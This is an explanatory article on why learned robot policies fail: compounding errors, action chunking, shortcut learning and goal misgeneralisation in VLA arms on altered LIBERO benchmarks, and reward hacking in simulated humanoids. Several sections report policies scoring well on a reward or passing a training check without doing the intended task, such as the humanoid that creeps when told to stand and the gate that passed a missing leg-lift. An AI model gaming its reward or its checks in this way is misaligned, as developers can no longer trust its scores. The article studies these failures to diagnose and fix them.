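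Randomness in a policy can also remove errors. Simchowitz and colleagues describe a simplified case in which each step multiplies an error by either $\rho$ or $-\rho$, with $\rho$ above 1, and the policy can't determine which. It applies a correction $\rho$ times the size of the error, in one of two directions with equal probability. Half the time this cancels the error, and otherwise the error grows by a factor of $2\rho$. With $\rho$ = 1.05, after five steps an average of 31 runs in 32 have no error left, and the other has an error 41 times the original. This policy is better than one whose errors always grow, but the outcome of a single run is harder to predict.

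Runs can also diverge because many policies execute some or all of a chunk of actions before using a new camera image. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) tested four policies on a physical SO-101, a small, inexpensive tabletop arm. One of them, ACT, executed all 100 actions in each chunk, so it went 3.3 seconds without using a new image at the recordings' rate of 30 frames a second. If somebody moves the target during that time, the arm continues towards the old position.

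Yet ACT succeeded in 37 of 40 attempts after training on 100 demonstrations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. An imperfect policy can amplify its own errors by reacting to them, but it doesn't react while carrying out a chunk of actions. If the machine is stable by itself, disturbances have time to fade during the chunk. Arms that take position targets often meet this condition, because a low-level controller keeps pulling them towards the target.

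In a simulated tool-hanging task, Zhang and colleagues found that success rose sharply when the arm executed slightly longer chunks of actions. Predicting long chunks but executing only the first action did not bring the same benefit. Chunking severely hurt performance on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that lacks the arm's stability. The pendulum example suggests why, since a lean would have time to double almost 16 times in 3.3 seconds without correction. A humanoid's policy may still be able to use chunks safely if the whole-body controller below it keeps correcting the robot's balance between the policy's observations. That would protect against a fall, but the robot could still reach for the place where a cup was before it moved.

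### How much repeated runs differ

Cowling also measured how consistently the physical arm could put a green ball in a basket while ignoring two red ones, using ten fixed arrangements of the balls. When he tested the same trained network twice on the same ten arrangements, the number of successes differed by 2 on average. Two sets of ten fair coin tosses differ by about 1.8 heads on average. Much of the outcome was therefore still unpredictable even when the network and the arrangement were known. Random sampling by the policies may explain some of this variation, and so may the lighting, which ranged from 117 to 394 lux at the front camera across the main tests. The study covers one task on one cheap arm, so the figure can't be applied to a humanoid.

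Simulation removes much of the physical variation, but not all of the uncertainty. In *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, Abbas and Seraj (2026) ran π0.5, a VLA, on a simulated arm. When they repeated runs with the same network and random seeds, about a third of the paired outcomes flipped between success and failure. The total number of successes can change much less, because flips in opposite directions cancel, so the average is easier to predict than a single attempt, as with Figure's forecast for its models. In one pair of reruns over 64 starts, the unchanged policy succeeded 13 times and then 9. In a larger set of repeated tests, *WorldToken* (2026) evaluated each of 50 policies three times on the same 1,150 episodes. The median gap between a policy's best and worst success rate was 1.39 percentage points, and the largest was 4.09.

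A policy's behaviour can differ more between two robots of the same model than between two runs on one robot. *SPACE* (2026) reports tests on two physical Franka FR3 arms with the same control software. A policy trained to output the control commands recorded on the first arm succeeded in 98% of attempts on that arm and 18% on the second. The researchers attribute the drop to differences in how the arms respond to the same command, which they expect to come from wear, manufacturing variation and factors such as cable tension. Their method, designed to avoid this dependence, transferred between the arms. Still, the first policy's failure shows that tests on one robot may not predict how the rest of a fleet will behave.

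No comparable retest figure is available for a humanoid, and one would be hard to get. *CLIFT* (2026), a study of humanoid policies, explains that researchers cannot reset a real robot to exactly the same state, and that small differences in object placement, lighting or wear can change a task's difficulty considerably. To limit this variation, the study reused the same starting arrangements for every comparison and averaged results over 100 attempts per task in each training cycle.

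### Corrective demonstrations and their cost

If errors grow because demonstrations rarely show a recovery, one remedy is to collect examples that do. In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a systematic way to do this, called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The developer first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations and lets it run. An expert then supplies the correct action for each state the policy reached, including those it reached by mistake. The developer adds these examples to the data, retrains the policy and repeats. In the simple model, the policy learns from the new examples what to do when $e_t$ is already large, which can bring $\lambda$ below 1.

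The first drawback is that somebody has to run an unfinished policy and let it make mistakes. This carries little risk when the robot is moving felt balls on a table, but a humanoid can fall on its hands and may damage them. The expert's job is also difficult, because nobody can dictate targets for the G1's 29 joints 50 times a second. A human expert would more realistically take over by remote control, and the data would then depend on how soon they noticed the problem. In simulation, another trained policy can act as the expert. This removes most of the labour, but the results again depend on how well the simulator matches the real robot.

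Asking an expert for help during training does not guarantee a solution either. The worst-case $H^2$ result in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* still holds when the learner can interact with the expert. Corrections are useful only if recovery is possible, so an expert can teach a robot little about what to do after it has dropped a glass.

Zhang and colleagues argue that repeated rounds of correction may be unnecessary. They add random noise to the expert's movements while recording the clean action the expert intended, then mix these recordings with ordinary ones. The learner gets examples of the expert recovering from small deviations without having to run its own bad policy. For smooth systems that the expert keeps stable, they prove that the error grows at most in proportion to the length of the task, rather than exponentially. On the simulated HalfCheetah, the method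 matched DAgger. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger sometimes did worse because its early policies performed so poorly that the states they reached were of little use for training.

These experiments used trained policies as experts, which tolerate being knocked off course thousands of times. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that random noise may be undesirable for highly dexterous robots. Their proof also assumes smooth dynamics, but a robot hand's dynamics change abruptly whenever it touches or releases an object.

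## When a policy has learned something other than the task

Corrective demonstrations can teach a policy to recover from errors, but the policy may still have learned something other than the task. An arm can reach smoothly, grasp firmly and carry away the wrong object. One common cause is a shortcut, a cue that predicted the right action in training but is not what the task depends on.

### How a shortcut forms

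Suppose an operator records a robot clearing cups in one kitchen and plates in another. Every recording comes with an instruction, but the wall tiles are enough to identify the task. A network that uses only the tiles to choose between cups and plates can therefore match the recorded actions as closely as one that uses the instruction. The difference shows only when somebody asks for a plate in the kitchen where the robot learned to clear cups.

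In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) created this situation on purpose. They fine-tuned π0, the predecessor of π0.5, to control an AgileX PIPER, a physical robot arm with two cameras pointed at it. In 20 demonstrations, the left camera recorded the arm putting a banana on a plate, with a yellow tablecloth on the table. In another 20, the right camera recorded the arm putting a watermelon on the plate, with no tablecloth. Only one fruit was present each time. The camera angle, the tablecloth and the visible fruit each identified the task, so the instruction added no information.

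In the test, both fruits were on the table, and the researchers asked for the one that had never appeared in that setting, such as the banana when the right camera was in use and there was no tablecloth. They ran ten trials for each condition. People then watched the videos and scored each trial 1 if the arm clearly went for the fruit that had appeared in that setting, 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, and 0.5 if its behaviour was unclear, for instance if it headed for a point between the two. The average was 0.8, so the arm mostly went for the wrong fruit, though this is a rough figure based on a few trials and human judgement.

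A companion experiment tested whether the shortcut arose only because this policy had never had to choose between two objects. A tissue bag and a snack bag were both on the table in every demonstration, and each instruction was paired with one camera. When the researchers swapped the cameras, the shortcut score was still 0.6 and the arm succeeded in only 20% of trials.

Xing and colleagues also measured how strongly the data invite a shortcut. Let $u$ be what the task depends on, here the target object and its instruction, and let $v$ be something irrelevant, here the camera view. Their measure is the normalised mutual information,

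$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)},$$

where $I$ is the information in bits that one variable gives about the other and $H$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of each. It runs from 0, when the two are unrelated, to 1, when each determines the other. Take two equally large sets of demonstrations that have no objects or views in common, and suppose that object and view vary independently within each set. Then

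$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{4}{C+4}, \qquad C = H(u_1)+H(u_2)+H(v_1)+H(v_2).$$

The measure is 1 when each set has one object and one view, since $C = 0$. It falls to 0.5 when each set has two equally common objects and two equally common views, since each entropy is then 1 bit and $C = 4$. Variety within each set weakens the link but can't remove it while the sets have nothing in common.

A shared object weakens it in another way. In the companion experiment, the researchers added demonstrations of a third object, recorded from both cameras. The shortcut score fell to 0 and success rose from 20% to 75%. If this object made up half of each set, the mutual information would be 0.5 bits, the two entropies 1.5 and 1, and the measure $2 \times 0.5/2.5 = 0.4$. The camera view would still carry some information about the object, so the measure describes the opportunity for a shortcut in the data and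 can't by itself predict what a policy will do.

Xing and colleagues use a simple linear model to suggest why networks tend to use the scene when the instruction is just as informative. The model has one weight for the scene, one for the instruction and a constant term, and is trained from zero weights to minimise squared error. The first training step changes each weight in proportion to the covariance between its input and the correct action. If the two scenes are ten times further apart in the network's features than the two instructions, the weight on the scene starts growing ten times faster. A VLA isn't linear, so this is only suggestive, but it matches the structure of Open X-Embodiment, a widely used collection of more than a million recordings that different groups made separately. Images from its different parts are far apart, while the instructions are similar.

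Only 165 of the roughly 182,000 tasks in this collection appear in more than one part. When Xing and colleagues instructed three policies trained on it to put a spoon on a towel in simulation, all three consistently reached for a coke instead, as in a task from another part of the data. So a large dataset alone doesn't prevent shortcuts, although the experiment doesn't identify which cue triggered the wrong behaviour.

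### Telling a wrong goal from lost competence

Researchers had already described a similar problem in software agents. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the far right of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles and ran to the right, often missing the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stressed that this can happen even if the developer specifies the reward correctly. One of their agents learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a partner that knew the order. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and collected penalties.

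Both are cases of goal misgeneralisation rather than reward hacking. In reward hacking, the stated reward itself fails to capture what the developer wanted. The classification also depends on the agents remaining competent. If the CoinRun agent had fallen into the first pit whenever somebody moved the coin, that would have been a failure of skill.

A robot's failure rate can't distinguish a policy that has learned a different task from one that is merely incompetent, because an arm that neatly delivers the plate and an arm that misses the cup both score zero on "fetch the cup". The researcher also has to check whether the robot completed some other recognisable task. Moving the object of that other task gives stronger evidence. If the arm adjusts and still gets the object, the behaviour is aimed at a result, whereas if it repeats the same path and misses, the behaviour is closer to replaying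 a fixed movement.

### What altered versions of LIBERO reveal

Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. Its four best-known groups are called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that the standard test tasks repeat the training tasks with the same instructions, objects and scenery, and only tiny changes in starting positions. A score above 90% may therefore show little more than that the policy has memorised the training tasks. Several research teams have built altered versions of LIBERO to find out what the policies learned.

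In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed one of seven things at a time: the object layout, camera, arm's starting pose, wording of the instruction, lighting, background or image noise. π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 15.8% with a different camera position and to 6.6% with a different starting pose. With the same two changes, OpenVLA, an open-source VLA from 2024, fell from 76.5% to 1.1% and 4.1%. Fei and colleagues summarise such results as a drop from 95% to below 30% under modest changes. "Modest" understates the camera changes, since they moved the camera up to twice as far away and swung it around the scene within cones of 15 to 75 degrees. These drops don't show a wrong goal either, because an arm that can't judge distances from a new viewpoint has lost competence.

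Rephrasing the instruction reduced success relatively little. To test whether the policies were interpreting the paraphrases correctly or not using the instruction at all, Fei and colleagues deleted it. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, did about as well as before on the Object tasks. When they instead asked for a different item in the same scene, for example tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to go for the original item.

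Zhou and colleagues made more drastic changes to a task where the arm puts a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper on the empty spot. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm moved in nearly the same way. "Memorised movement" is a better description here than "wrong goal", because an arm that closes on an empty spot isn't competently pursuing any goal.

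Their headline result, a fall from over 90% to 0.0%, doesn't hold for every policy or every change. When objects moved in the Goal tasks, OpenVLA and π0 scored 0, while π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) repeated the position test in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* after correcting how the benchmark software delivers instructions. π0.5 scored between 9.4% on the Long tasks and 46.6% on the Spatial tasks. The newer GR00T N1.7 scored between 0 and 2.2% across the four task groups, so a newer policy doesn't necessarily do better.

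LIBERO-CF comes closest to testing for a wrong goal. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) kept the familiar scenes but requested a different, feasible task. The arm, controlled by π0.5, completed the requested task in 13.2% of runs and the task it had practised in that scene in 60.9%. It completed neither in at least a quarter of runs. Lost competence may explain many of those failures, since some requests involved objects it had not met during fine-tuning.

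When Fang and colleagues removed the practised object from the Spatial scenes and repeated the same requests, π0.5's success rate rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. So in many of the earlier failures, the arm could probably have done the requested task but went for the familiar object instead. This is good evidence of goal misgeneralisation, at least in the behavioural sense.

The Goal tasks help test this explanation because all ten take place in the same scene, so the scene can't identify the task. If policies use the scene when it is informative, deleting the instruction should do the most harm here. Fang and colleagues found that it did. Without instructions, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded on 98.2% of the Object tasks but only 10.0% of the Goal tasks. Fei and colleagues reported a large drop for the same model only on the Long tasks, which is hard to reconcile with this result. *Encoded but Not in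 Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) supports Fang's finding. When π0.5 was given random sentences as instructions, its success rate fell from 98.0% to 11.7% on the Goal tasks, but only to 64.9% on the Object tasks.

### Instructions that select the wrong routine

These policies don't ignore language entirely, since the random sentences made them perform worse. Chen and colleagues propose that an instruction often selects a familiar routine, and that the policy then uses camera images to adjust how the arm carries it out.

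$H(T \mid \ell)$ is the uncertainty about the task $T$ that remains once the instruction $\ell$ is known, and $H(T \mid s)$ is the same quantity for the scene $s$. In LIBERO's training data, $H(T \mid \ell)$ is close to zero, and $H(T \mid s)$ is also close to zero outside the Goal tasks. The policy can therefore select a routine from either cue that identifies the task, and never has to combine the two to work out what this instruction requires in this scene.

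Chen and colleagues changed instructions and scenes in 381 targeted tests of π0.5 and compared each run with known behaviours. In 69% of the tests, the arm followed a familiar behaviour, usually the original task, sometimes another task from its training, and occasionally a mixture. In 27% it did what the change required or came close, and in 4% its movement had no recognisable structure. GR00T N1.7 followed a familiar behaviour in 73% of its tests. A second person labelled 117 of the π0.5 tests and mostly agreed on which runs looked familiar. Because the researchers designed these tests to provoke failures, the 69% figure shows what the failures look like but not how often they occur in ordinary use.

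Chen and colleagues also ran the stronger test described above, in which the rival object moves. When they shifted the target by 10 cm, π0.5 followed it. In nine runs they swapped two objects and then shifted them. Every time, the arm went to the object in the target's old place and followed its shift, so it was correcting its aim, but toward the wrong object. These corrections can also be missing, as when Zhou and colleagues' arm closed on an empty spot. There is no sharp line between the two VLA failures, and which one occurs depends on the model and the change.

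Chen and colleagues pushed π0.5 from one routine towards another without changing the scene or the instruction. They replaced the numbers that the vision-language part passes to the movement part with numbers computed for a different task. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of 200 control runs. It never completed the other task, perhaps because the replacement also cut it off from a current view of the scene. So these numbers affect where the arm heads, but they aren't a complete description of a goal that can be swapped for another.

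Jiang and colleagues examined the same part of the process by changing only the name of the target in the instruction. They tested two VLAs in simulation and in six real scenes. The table gives their results alongside those from LIBERO-CF.

| Test | Policy | Completed the requested task | Completed the familiar task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-CF, simulated arm (Fang and colleagues) | OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
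| Same | π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| Same | π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| New target, simulated arm (Jiang and colleagues) | π0.5 | 11.5% | 69.5% |
| Same | GR00T N1.7 | 0.5% | 90.9% |
| New target, real scenes (Jiang and colleagues) | π0.5 | 5.8% | 74.2% |
| Same | GR00T N1.7 | 3.3% | 90.8% |

Two models that also learn to predict future camera images did no better in simulation. One completed the new task in 1.3% of runs and the other in none.

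Yet the name of the new target was still present inside the networks. Jiang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal numbers that the two VLAs compute from the words of the instruction, and the classifiers identified the requested object almost perfectly. The instruction names the object, so the classifiers only had to recover a word from its own representation, but their success shows that fine-tuning had not erased the word. By the researchers' measure, the instruction contributed about 10% of the input to π0.5's action generation in the real scenes and about 13% for GR00T N1.7. They don't claim that this small share causes the failures.

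Predicting GR00T N1.7's behaviour in these scenes from the instruction would nearly always give the wrong answer, while predicting it only from the task that went with each scene in training would give the right one about nine times in ten. The behaviour is quite regular, but the user usually hasn't seen the training data needed to predict it.

### Whether more varied data helps

Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 successful simulated runs with varied scenes and trained OpenVLA-OFT further on them. Its overall success rate on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. The original OpenVLA scored 15.6% on the same benchmark and π0 scored 53.6%, so there has been progress. Most of the new gain came from tests with a changed camera, where success rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. With a changed starting pose, the retrained policy still succeeded only 30.3% of the time.

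The retrained model's training runs came from the same generator as the LIBERO-Plus test, so the result shows that a policy can learn to cope with kinds of change it has practised. The language part of the test mostly rewords the request without changing what the arm should do, so a policy can pass it while ignoring the request. The retrained model's 85.8% on language therefore doesn't rule out severe failures on LIBERO-CF.

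Training can also prepare a policy for delays. In *Leap-VLA*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a policy in which a slow vision-language part passes its reading of the scene to a faster movement part, somewhat as in Helix 02. The movement part has to keep working from an old reading until the next one arrives. When they slowed the updates to one every two seconds, a policy trained without such delays succeeded on 61.4% of LIBERO's Spatial tasks, compared with 97.5% for one fine-tuned at the slower rate. The timing mismatch had made the policy less competent, but training on readings of different ages, and giving the movement part the age of each one, raised success to 95.5%.

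But adding variety can make a shortcut worse if the variety is tied to the task. Xing and colleagues trained a small VLA on simulated tasks, each with its own camera view, and increased the number of views from two to ten. Success on new combinations of view and task fell to zero, because each extra view was another reliable cue to a task. Repeating familiar demonstrations doesn't help much either. Chen and colleagues raised the share of LIBERO's original data from 25% to 100%, and success with swapped positions or new tasks stayed at least 34 points lower than on the familiar version.

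If recording new demonstrations is too expensive, developers can edit existing ones. In the banana experiment, Xing and colleagues cut the fruit out of the recorded images, filled in the background and pasted the other fruit in its place, then added the original fruit back as a distraction. The shortcut score fell from 0.8 to 0.25. In simulation, a similar edit lowered it only from 1.0 to 0.68.

### Pairs that make the instruction insufficient

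Chen and colleagues address this problem by training the policy on pairs of demonstrations that share an instruction but have different scenes. Each scene requires a different movement, so the instruction alone no longer determines what the robot should do. They use both demonstrations in a pair in the same training update. In LIBERO, they made the second scene by mirroring or shifting the first, replayed the movement with the same change applied, and kept the new demonstration only if it succeeded.

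The two scenes must look different in the camera image. An early version mirrored scenes from front to back, which left the most visible objects in roughly the same part of the image even though the arm had to move differently. Success on ordinary Object tasks fell from 94% to 24% because the policy had lost its shortcut and had no usable cue to replace it.

With better pairs, π0.5's average success after a position swap rose from 36% to 59% in simulation, but its success on new tasks rose only from 21% to 28%. A physical test on a UR5e, an industrial robot arm, showed a much larger effect. The researchers kept the number of demonstrations at 400 and compared training on one layout with training on four that required different reaches. When objects were in positions not covered in training, the policy trained on one layout succeeded in 3 of 40 trials, compared with 30 for four layouts and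 35 for matched pairs. The extra demonstrations of the single layout evidently did little to help the policy handle new positions.

The benefit is narrow, though. In the Spatial tasks every instruction mentions a bowl, and the pairs differed only in where things were. After this training, when asked for a new destination, π0.5 still put the object in its original place in 3 of 30 runs, down from 29 of 30. But when the researchers asked for a different object, it still picked up the bowl. GR00T N1.7 also remained weak on one of the position tests. Even the better of two versions trained on such data succeeded in only 7.0% of the Object tasks after a swap. A developer would have to anticipate and demonstrate every distinction that matters in a home, which raises the problem of unknown hazardous scenarios again.

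### Giving the instruction more weight

Fang and colleagues leave the trained policy alone and change how it computes an action. For the same camera image, they obtain one action with the instruction, $a_{\text{cond}}$, and one without it, $a_{\text{uncond}}$. They attribute the difference to the instruction and enlarge it:

$$a = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}}).$$

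At $\omega = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary policy. Suppose the image alone would send the gripper 10 cm to the left, towards the familiar object, and adding the instruction reduces this to 4 cm. With $\omega = 1.5$, the setting Fang and colleagues used for π0.5, the gripper moves 1 cm to the left. With $\omega = 3$ it moves 8 cm to the right. This is risky because the formula extrapolates to a movement that neither version of the policy produced, and Fang and colleagues found that too large an $\omega$ made the arm less accurate.

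On LIBERO-CF, the method raised π0.5's success on requested tasks from 13.2% to 16.8% with no extra training, and to 21.7% when a separately trained vision-only policy provided $a_{\text{uncond}}$. It reduced completions of the old task much more, from 60.9% to 36.2%, so the arm often stopped doing the old task without completing the requested one. This might still be an improvement in a home, depending on what the arm does instead.

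The method did better on a physical Franka arm, where the researchers also varied how many demonstrations the policy had of the less familiar tasks. Each familiar task had 20. They tested four less familiar ones ten times each, and the totals over those 40 trials were:

| Demonstrations of each less familiar task | π0.5 alone | With the instruction strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 20 |
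| 2 | 22 | 30 |

Two demonstrations helped more than the formula did, and combining them with the formula helped most. It is encouraging that so few were enough, but the demonstrations showed variations on a skill the arm already had, such as picking up the left cup instead of the middle one. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that strengthening the instruction can't supply a missing skill.

Sometimes a robot should respond to an instruction by doing nothing. Yang and colleagues paired LIBERO scenes with instructions from other scenes and found that their policy kept manipulating whatever was in front of it. They added a check to stop the arm when the request doesn't fit the scene, and report that it did so without reducing success on feasible requests. The check wouldn't solve the problem that LIBERO-CF exposes, where the request fits the scene but the arm still does something else.

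### What carries over to humanoids

Most of these results come from simulated arms, and the physical tests on the PIPER, Franka and UR5e involved small numbers of tabletop trials. No equivalent test on a walking humanoid seems to exist. The closest evidence comes from GR00T N1.7, which NVIDIA's workflow fine-tunes for the Unitree G1. The model's weak results after fine-tuning on other tasks suggest that the G1 could have similar problems, but they don't establish a failure rate, because the outcome depends heavily on the demonstrations used.

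When Figure tested Helix 2.5 in unfamiliar homes, its successes were valuable evidence against shortcuts tied to a particular room. But they provide almost no evidence about whether the robot would have obeyed a different request, because each chore had its own fine-tuned version of the model. A version trained only to make beds can make the bed without using the instruction.

A humanoid's policy should be less likely than an arm's to identify a task from one fixed viewpoint, because the head camera moves as the robot walks. But it may be more likely to rely on the room, because a robot trained in ordinary homes will mostly see beds when somebody wants a bed made and dishwashers when somebody wants dishes put away. A policy that relied on the room would do the right thing nearly every day but fail when the request was unusual, for instance if somebody asked it to take one clean glass out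 of the dishwasher and leave the rest.

Existing laboratories could test for this. The tester would put a humanoid in a room where at least two chores are possible, ask for each in turn without moving anything, and record which chore it completed as well as whether it succeeded. Ideally, the robot would already have done the less usual chore elsewhere, so that a failure couldn't be explained by a missing skill.

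## Rewards and simulators that produce unwanted behaviour

Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, so a policy trained this way can't learn shortcuts from recorded scenes, but it can still behave in unwanted ways. The reward may reinforce behaviour the developer didn't intend, or the simulator may allow a movement that fails on the real robot.

### How a humanoid learns to stand up

Getting up from the floor is a useful example because a walking humanoid will eventually fall, and a badly trained recovery can be violent. *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes HoST, a controller for a version of the Unitree G1 with 23 driven joints, trained on 4,096 simulated copies of the robot at once.

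Each copy starts on the ground, on a slope, or with a platform or wall supporting its trunk. Fifty times a second, the policy reads the joint positions and speeds and the body's tilt and rotation, then outputs a change in the target for every joint. An attempt lasts 500 steps, or ten seconds. At each step the simulator computes a weighted sum of reward terms,

$$r_t = \sum_i w_i\, r_i(s_t, a_t).$$

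A second network, called the critic, learns to predict how much reward is still to come. Training makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the critic predicted, and less likely if it led to less. It also limits how far each update can change the policy.

HoST's reward has more than 25 terms, which Huang and colleagues sort into four groups:

| Group | Weight | What the terms reward or penalise |
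|---|---|---|
| Task | 2.5 | Head at least 1 m up, body upright |
| Style | 1 | Extreme waist, hip, knee and shoulder angles, feet too far apart, feet not flat |
| Regularisation | 0.1 | Torque, power, joint speed, acceleration and abrupt changes of action |
| After standing | 1 | Staying upright and still at the right height |

Each group of reward terms has its own critic. When the researchers used a single critic for the sum of all the terms, the simulated robot never stood up, even though the terms were the same.

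Random movements rarely get a robot from the floor to its knees, so Huang and colleagues used a curriculum, which makes the task easy at first and harder as the policy improves. An upward force of 200 N, more than half the weight of the 35 kg robot, pulls on its base once the trunk is nearly vertical. The force drops by 20 N when the head reaches the target height at the end of an attempt. A second curriculum gradually cuts the largest allowed action to a quarter of its original size. Without this limit, the policy still learned to stand up, but it did so violently, scoring 9.5 for jerkiness on flat ground, compared with 2.9 with the limit.

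The physics also varied between copies. The trunk could be 2 kg lighter or 5 kg heavier than specified, the friction coefficient ranged from 0.1 to 1, and commands could arrive up to 100 milliseconds late. The researchers then loaded the policy onto a physical G1 without further training, and it stood up in all 20 attempts. A version trained without a smoothness constraint, which discourages very different actions in similar states, succeeded in 11.

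In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained walking policies in simulation for the G1 and the Booster T1, another humanoid, in 15 minutes on one graphics card. They describe a development loop in which developers test a policy on the robot, correct the simulator where the test exposes a mismatch, and train again. Faster training lets developers correct a fault sooner, but they still have to notice it first.

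### High scores for the wrong behaviour

Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general introduction to the field, gives the example of a drone that earns a reward for network coverage by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low. It also summarises a formal definition that Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected total of the stated reward for a policy $\pi$, and $J_T(\pi)$ the expected total of what the developer really wants. The stated reward is hackable if there are two policies for which

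$$J_R(\pi') > J_R(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_T(\pi') < J_T(\pi).$$

Most practical rewards meet this definition to some degree, so the definition doesn't separate a harmless flaw from a serious one. It also doesn't establish whether training will produce the bad policy.

Simulated humanoids can earn a high reward while moving in ways nobody wanted. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which language models write rewards and revise them after seeing the results. On the walking and crawling tasks of HumanoidBench, a simulated benchmark, 9 of 67 learned policies earned over 75% of the benchmark's own reward. Two of the paper's authors watched the videos and judged all nine unnatural. To check that the fault lay in the benchmark's reward rather than the training, the researchers also wrote two policies by hand. One hopped along facing backwards and the other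 rocked in place, and both earned a comparable reward. Only two people rated the videos, but the handwritten policies show the flaw in the reward without depending on anyone's judgement of what looks natural.

### A robot that creeps when told to stand

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) documents several related failures in a single project that trained a simulated humanoid, 1.91 m tall and weighing 69 kg. Bora worked alone on a laptop and trained one lineage of policies through four stages in about 14 hours. Because the study used one training seed and no physical robot, it can't show how often such failures happen. It does explain why they happened here, and the mathematics behind several of them doesn't depend on the number of runs.

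A common reward for walking compares the robot's velocity with the commanded velocity using a bell-shaped, or Gaussian, function. When the command is to stand still and the robot drifts at speed $v$, this term becomes

$$r(v) = e^{-v^2/\sigma^2}.$$

Bora set $\sigma$ to 0.5 m/s. Standing still earns 1, but drifting at 0.2 m/s still earns $e^{-0.16} \approx 0.85$.

If this were the whole reward, standing still would be the best choice. But drifting also affects the other terms, for example because small steps forward can make balancing easier. Let $g(v)$ collect all these other effects, so that the total is $f(v) = e^{-v^2/\sigma^2} + g(v)$. Its slope is

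$$f'(v) = -\frac{2v}{\sigma^2}\,e^{-v^2/\sigma^2} + g'(v).$$

At $v = 0$ the first part vanishes and leaves $f'(0) = g'(0)$. If drifting has any benefit near zero, a little drift scores better than none. For a benefit of $g(v) = bv$, the best speed is roughly $b\sigma^2/2$, so with $b = 0.8$ the robot would score highest by creeping at about 0.1 m/s. Bora's robot crept forward whenever it received a command to stand.

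The remedy is to subtract a linear cost $\lambda|v|$, which has a slope of $\lambda$ even at the smallest speeds. Just above zero the slope of the total becomes $g'(0) - \lambda$. It is negative if $\lambda$ is larger than $g'(0)$, and standing still then scores better than any small drift. Bora used $\lambda$ = 1.5 and applied the cost only when the command was zero. For a Gaussian term with a weight of 1, the two penalties compare as follows:

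| Drift | Lost from the Gaussian term | Linear cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 m/s | 0.0004 | 0.015 |
| 0.05 m/s | 0.010 | 0.075 |
| 0.2 m/s | 0.148 | 0.300 |

With the linear cost, the robot drifted at 0.01–0.04 m/s. At 0.04 m/s, it would still travel 2.4 m in a minute. The derivation shows where the score is highest, but training doesn't necessarily reach that point.

Bora had removed a penalty on turning the waist because it came from the settings for a robot that turns with its hips. On rough terrain, the waist then rotated to its limit of 45° and stayed there for every recorded step. No reward term set the waist's angle, so if twisting further brought even a slight benefit elsewhere in the reward, the joint could turn all the way to its limit. A quadratic penalty on the angle can move the best position back inside the range if it is strong enough to outweigh that benefit.

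Every statistic Bora logged looked better with the twisted waist. The reward was 27.4, compared with 25.7 for the corrected policy, and the robot fell in 2.8% of attempts instead of 5.3%. The correction changed the reward function, so the two rewards may not be strictly comparable, but the fall rates are, and the twisted robot may really have been steadier. But its waist couldn't do anything else, and Bora hadn't included that ability in the reward. In the final version, the policy receives a target waist angle of up to 40° to either side and earns reward for matching it.

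Leaving a movement out of the reward doesn't always produce unwanted behaviour, as the pancake-flipping arm showed, but the developer can't tell from the reward alone whether it will.

### Tests that passed a missing skill

Bora also wanted the robot to lift one leg, following a motion written by hand. A curriculum gate, the rule that decides when to make a task harder, enlarged the lift whenever the average tracking error stayed below 0.25 radians. The gate averaged this error over all the tracked joints and the whole motion. Suppose there are $n$ joints, one of them misses its target by $e^*$ for a fraction $\rho$ of the motion, and every other error is at most $\epsilon$. Then the average satisfies

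$$\bar e \le \frac{\rho\, e^*}{n} + \epsilon.$$

With ten joints, $\rho$ = 0.3 and no other errors, one joint would have to miss its target by about 8.3 radians, more than a full turn, before the gate stopped the difficulty from rising. In the actual run, the hip of the lifting leg missed by 59° and the robot kept both feet on the ground, yet the average error was only 0.06–0.07 radians. The gate raised the difficulty seven times, each time about as soon as the rules allowed. An extra rule against falling didn't help, because a robot with both feet down is unlikely to fall.

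Bora recommends recording how often a gate refuses, since one that always passes gives no information about skill. A better gate would check the largest error among the moving joints and confirm from contact forces that the foot has left the ground. Even this can go wrong, as when Bora required the foot to spend 50% of the swing in the air, although the hand-written motion itself managed only about 30% at half size. The gate's settings also need saving with the network. When Bora began a new training stage, the speed curriculum restarted at 1.0 m/s instead of the 1.7 m/s it had reached, so training no longer included the policy's fastest walking.

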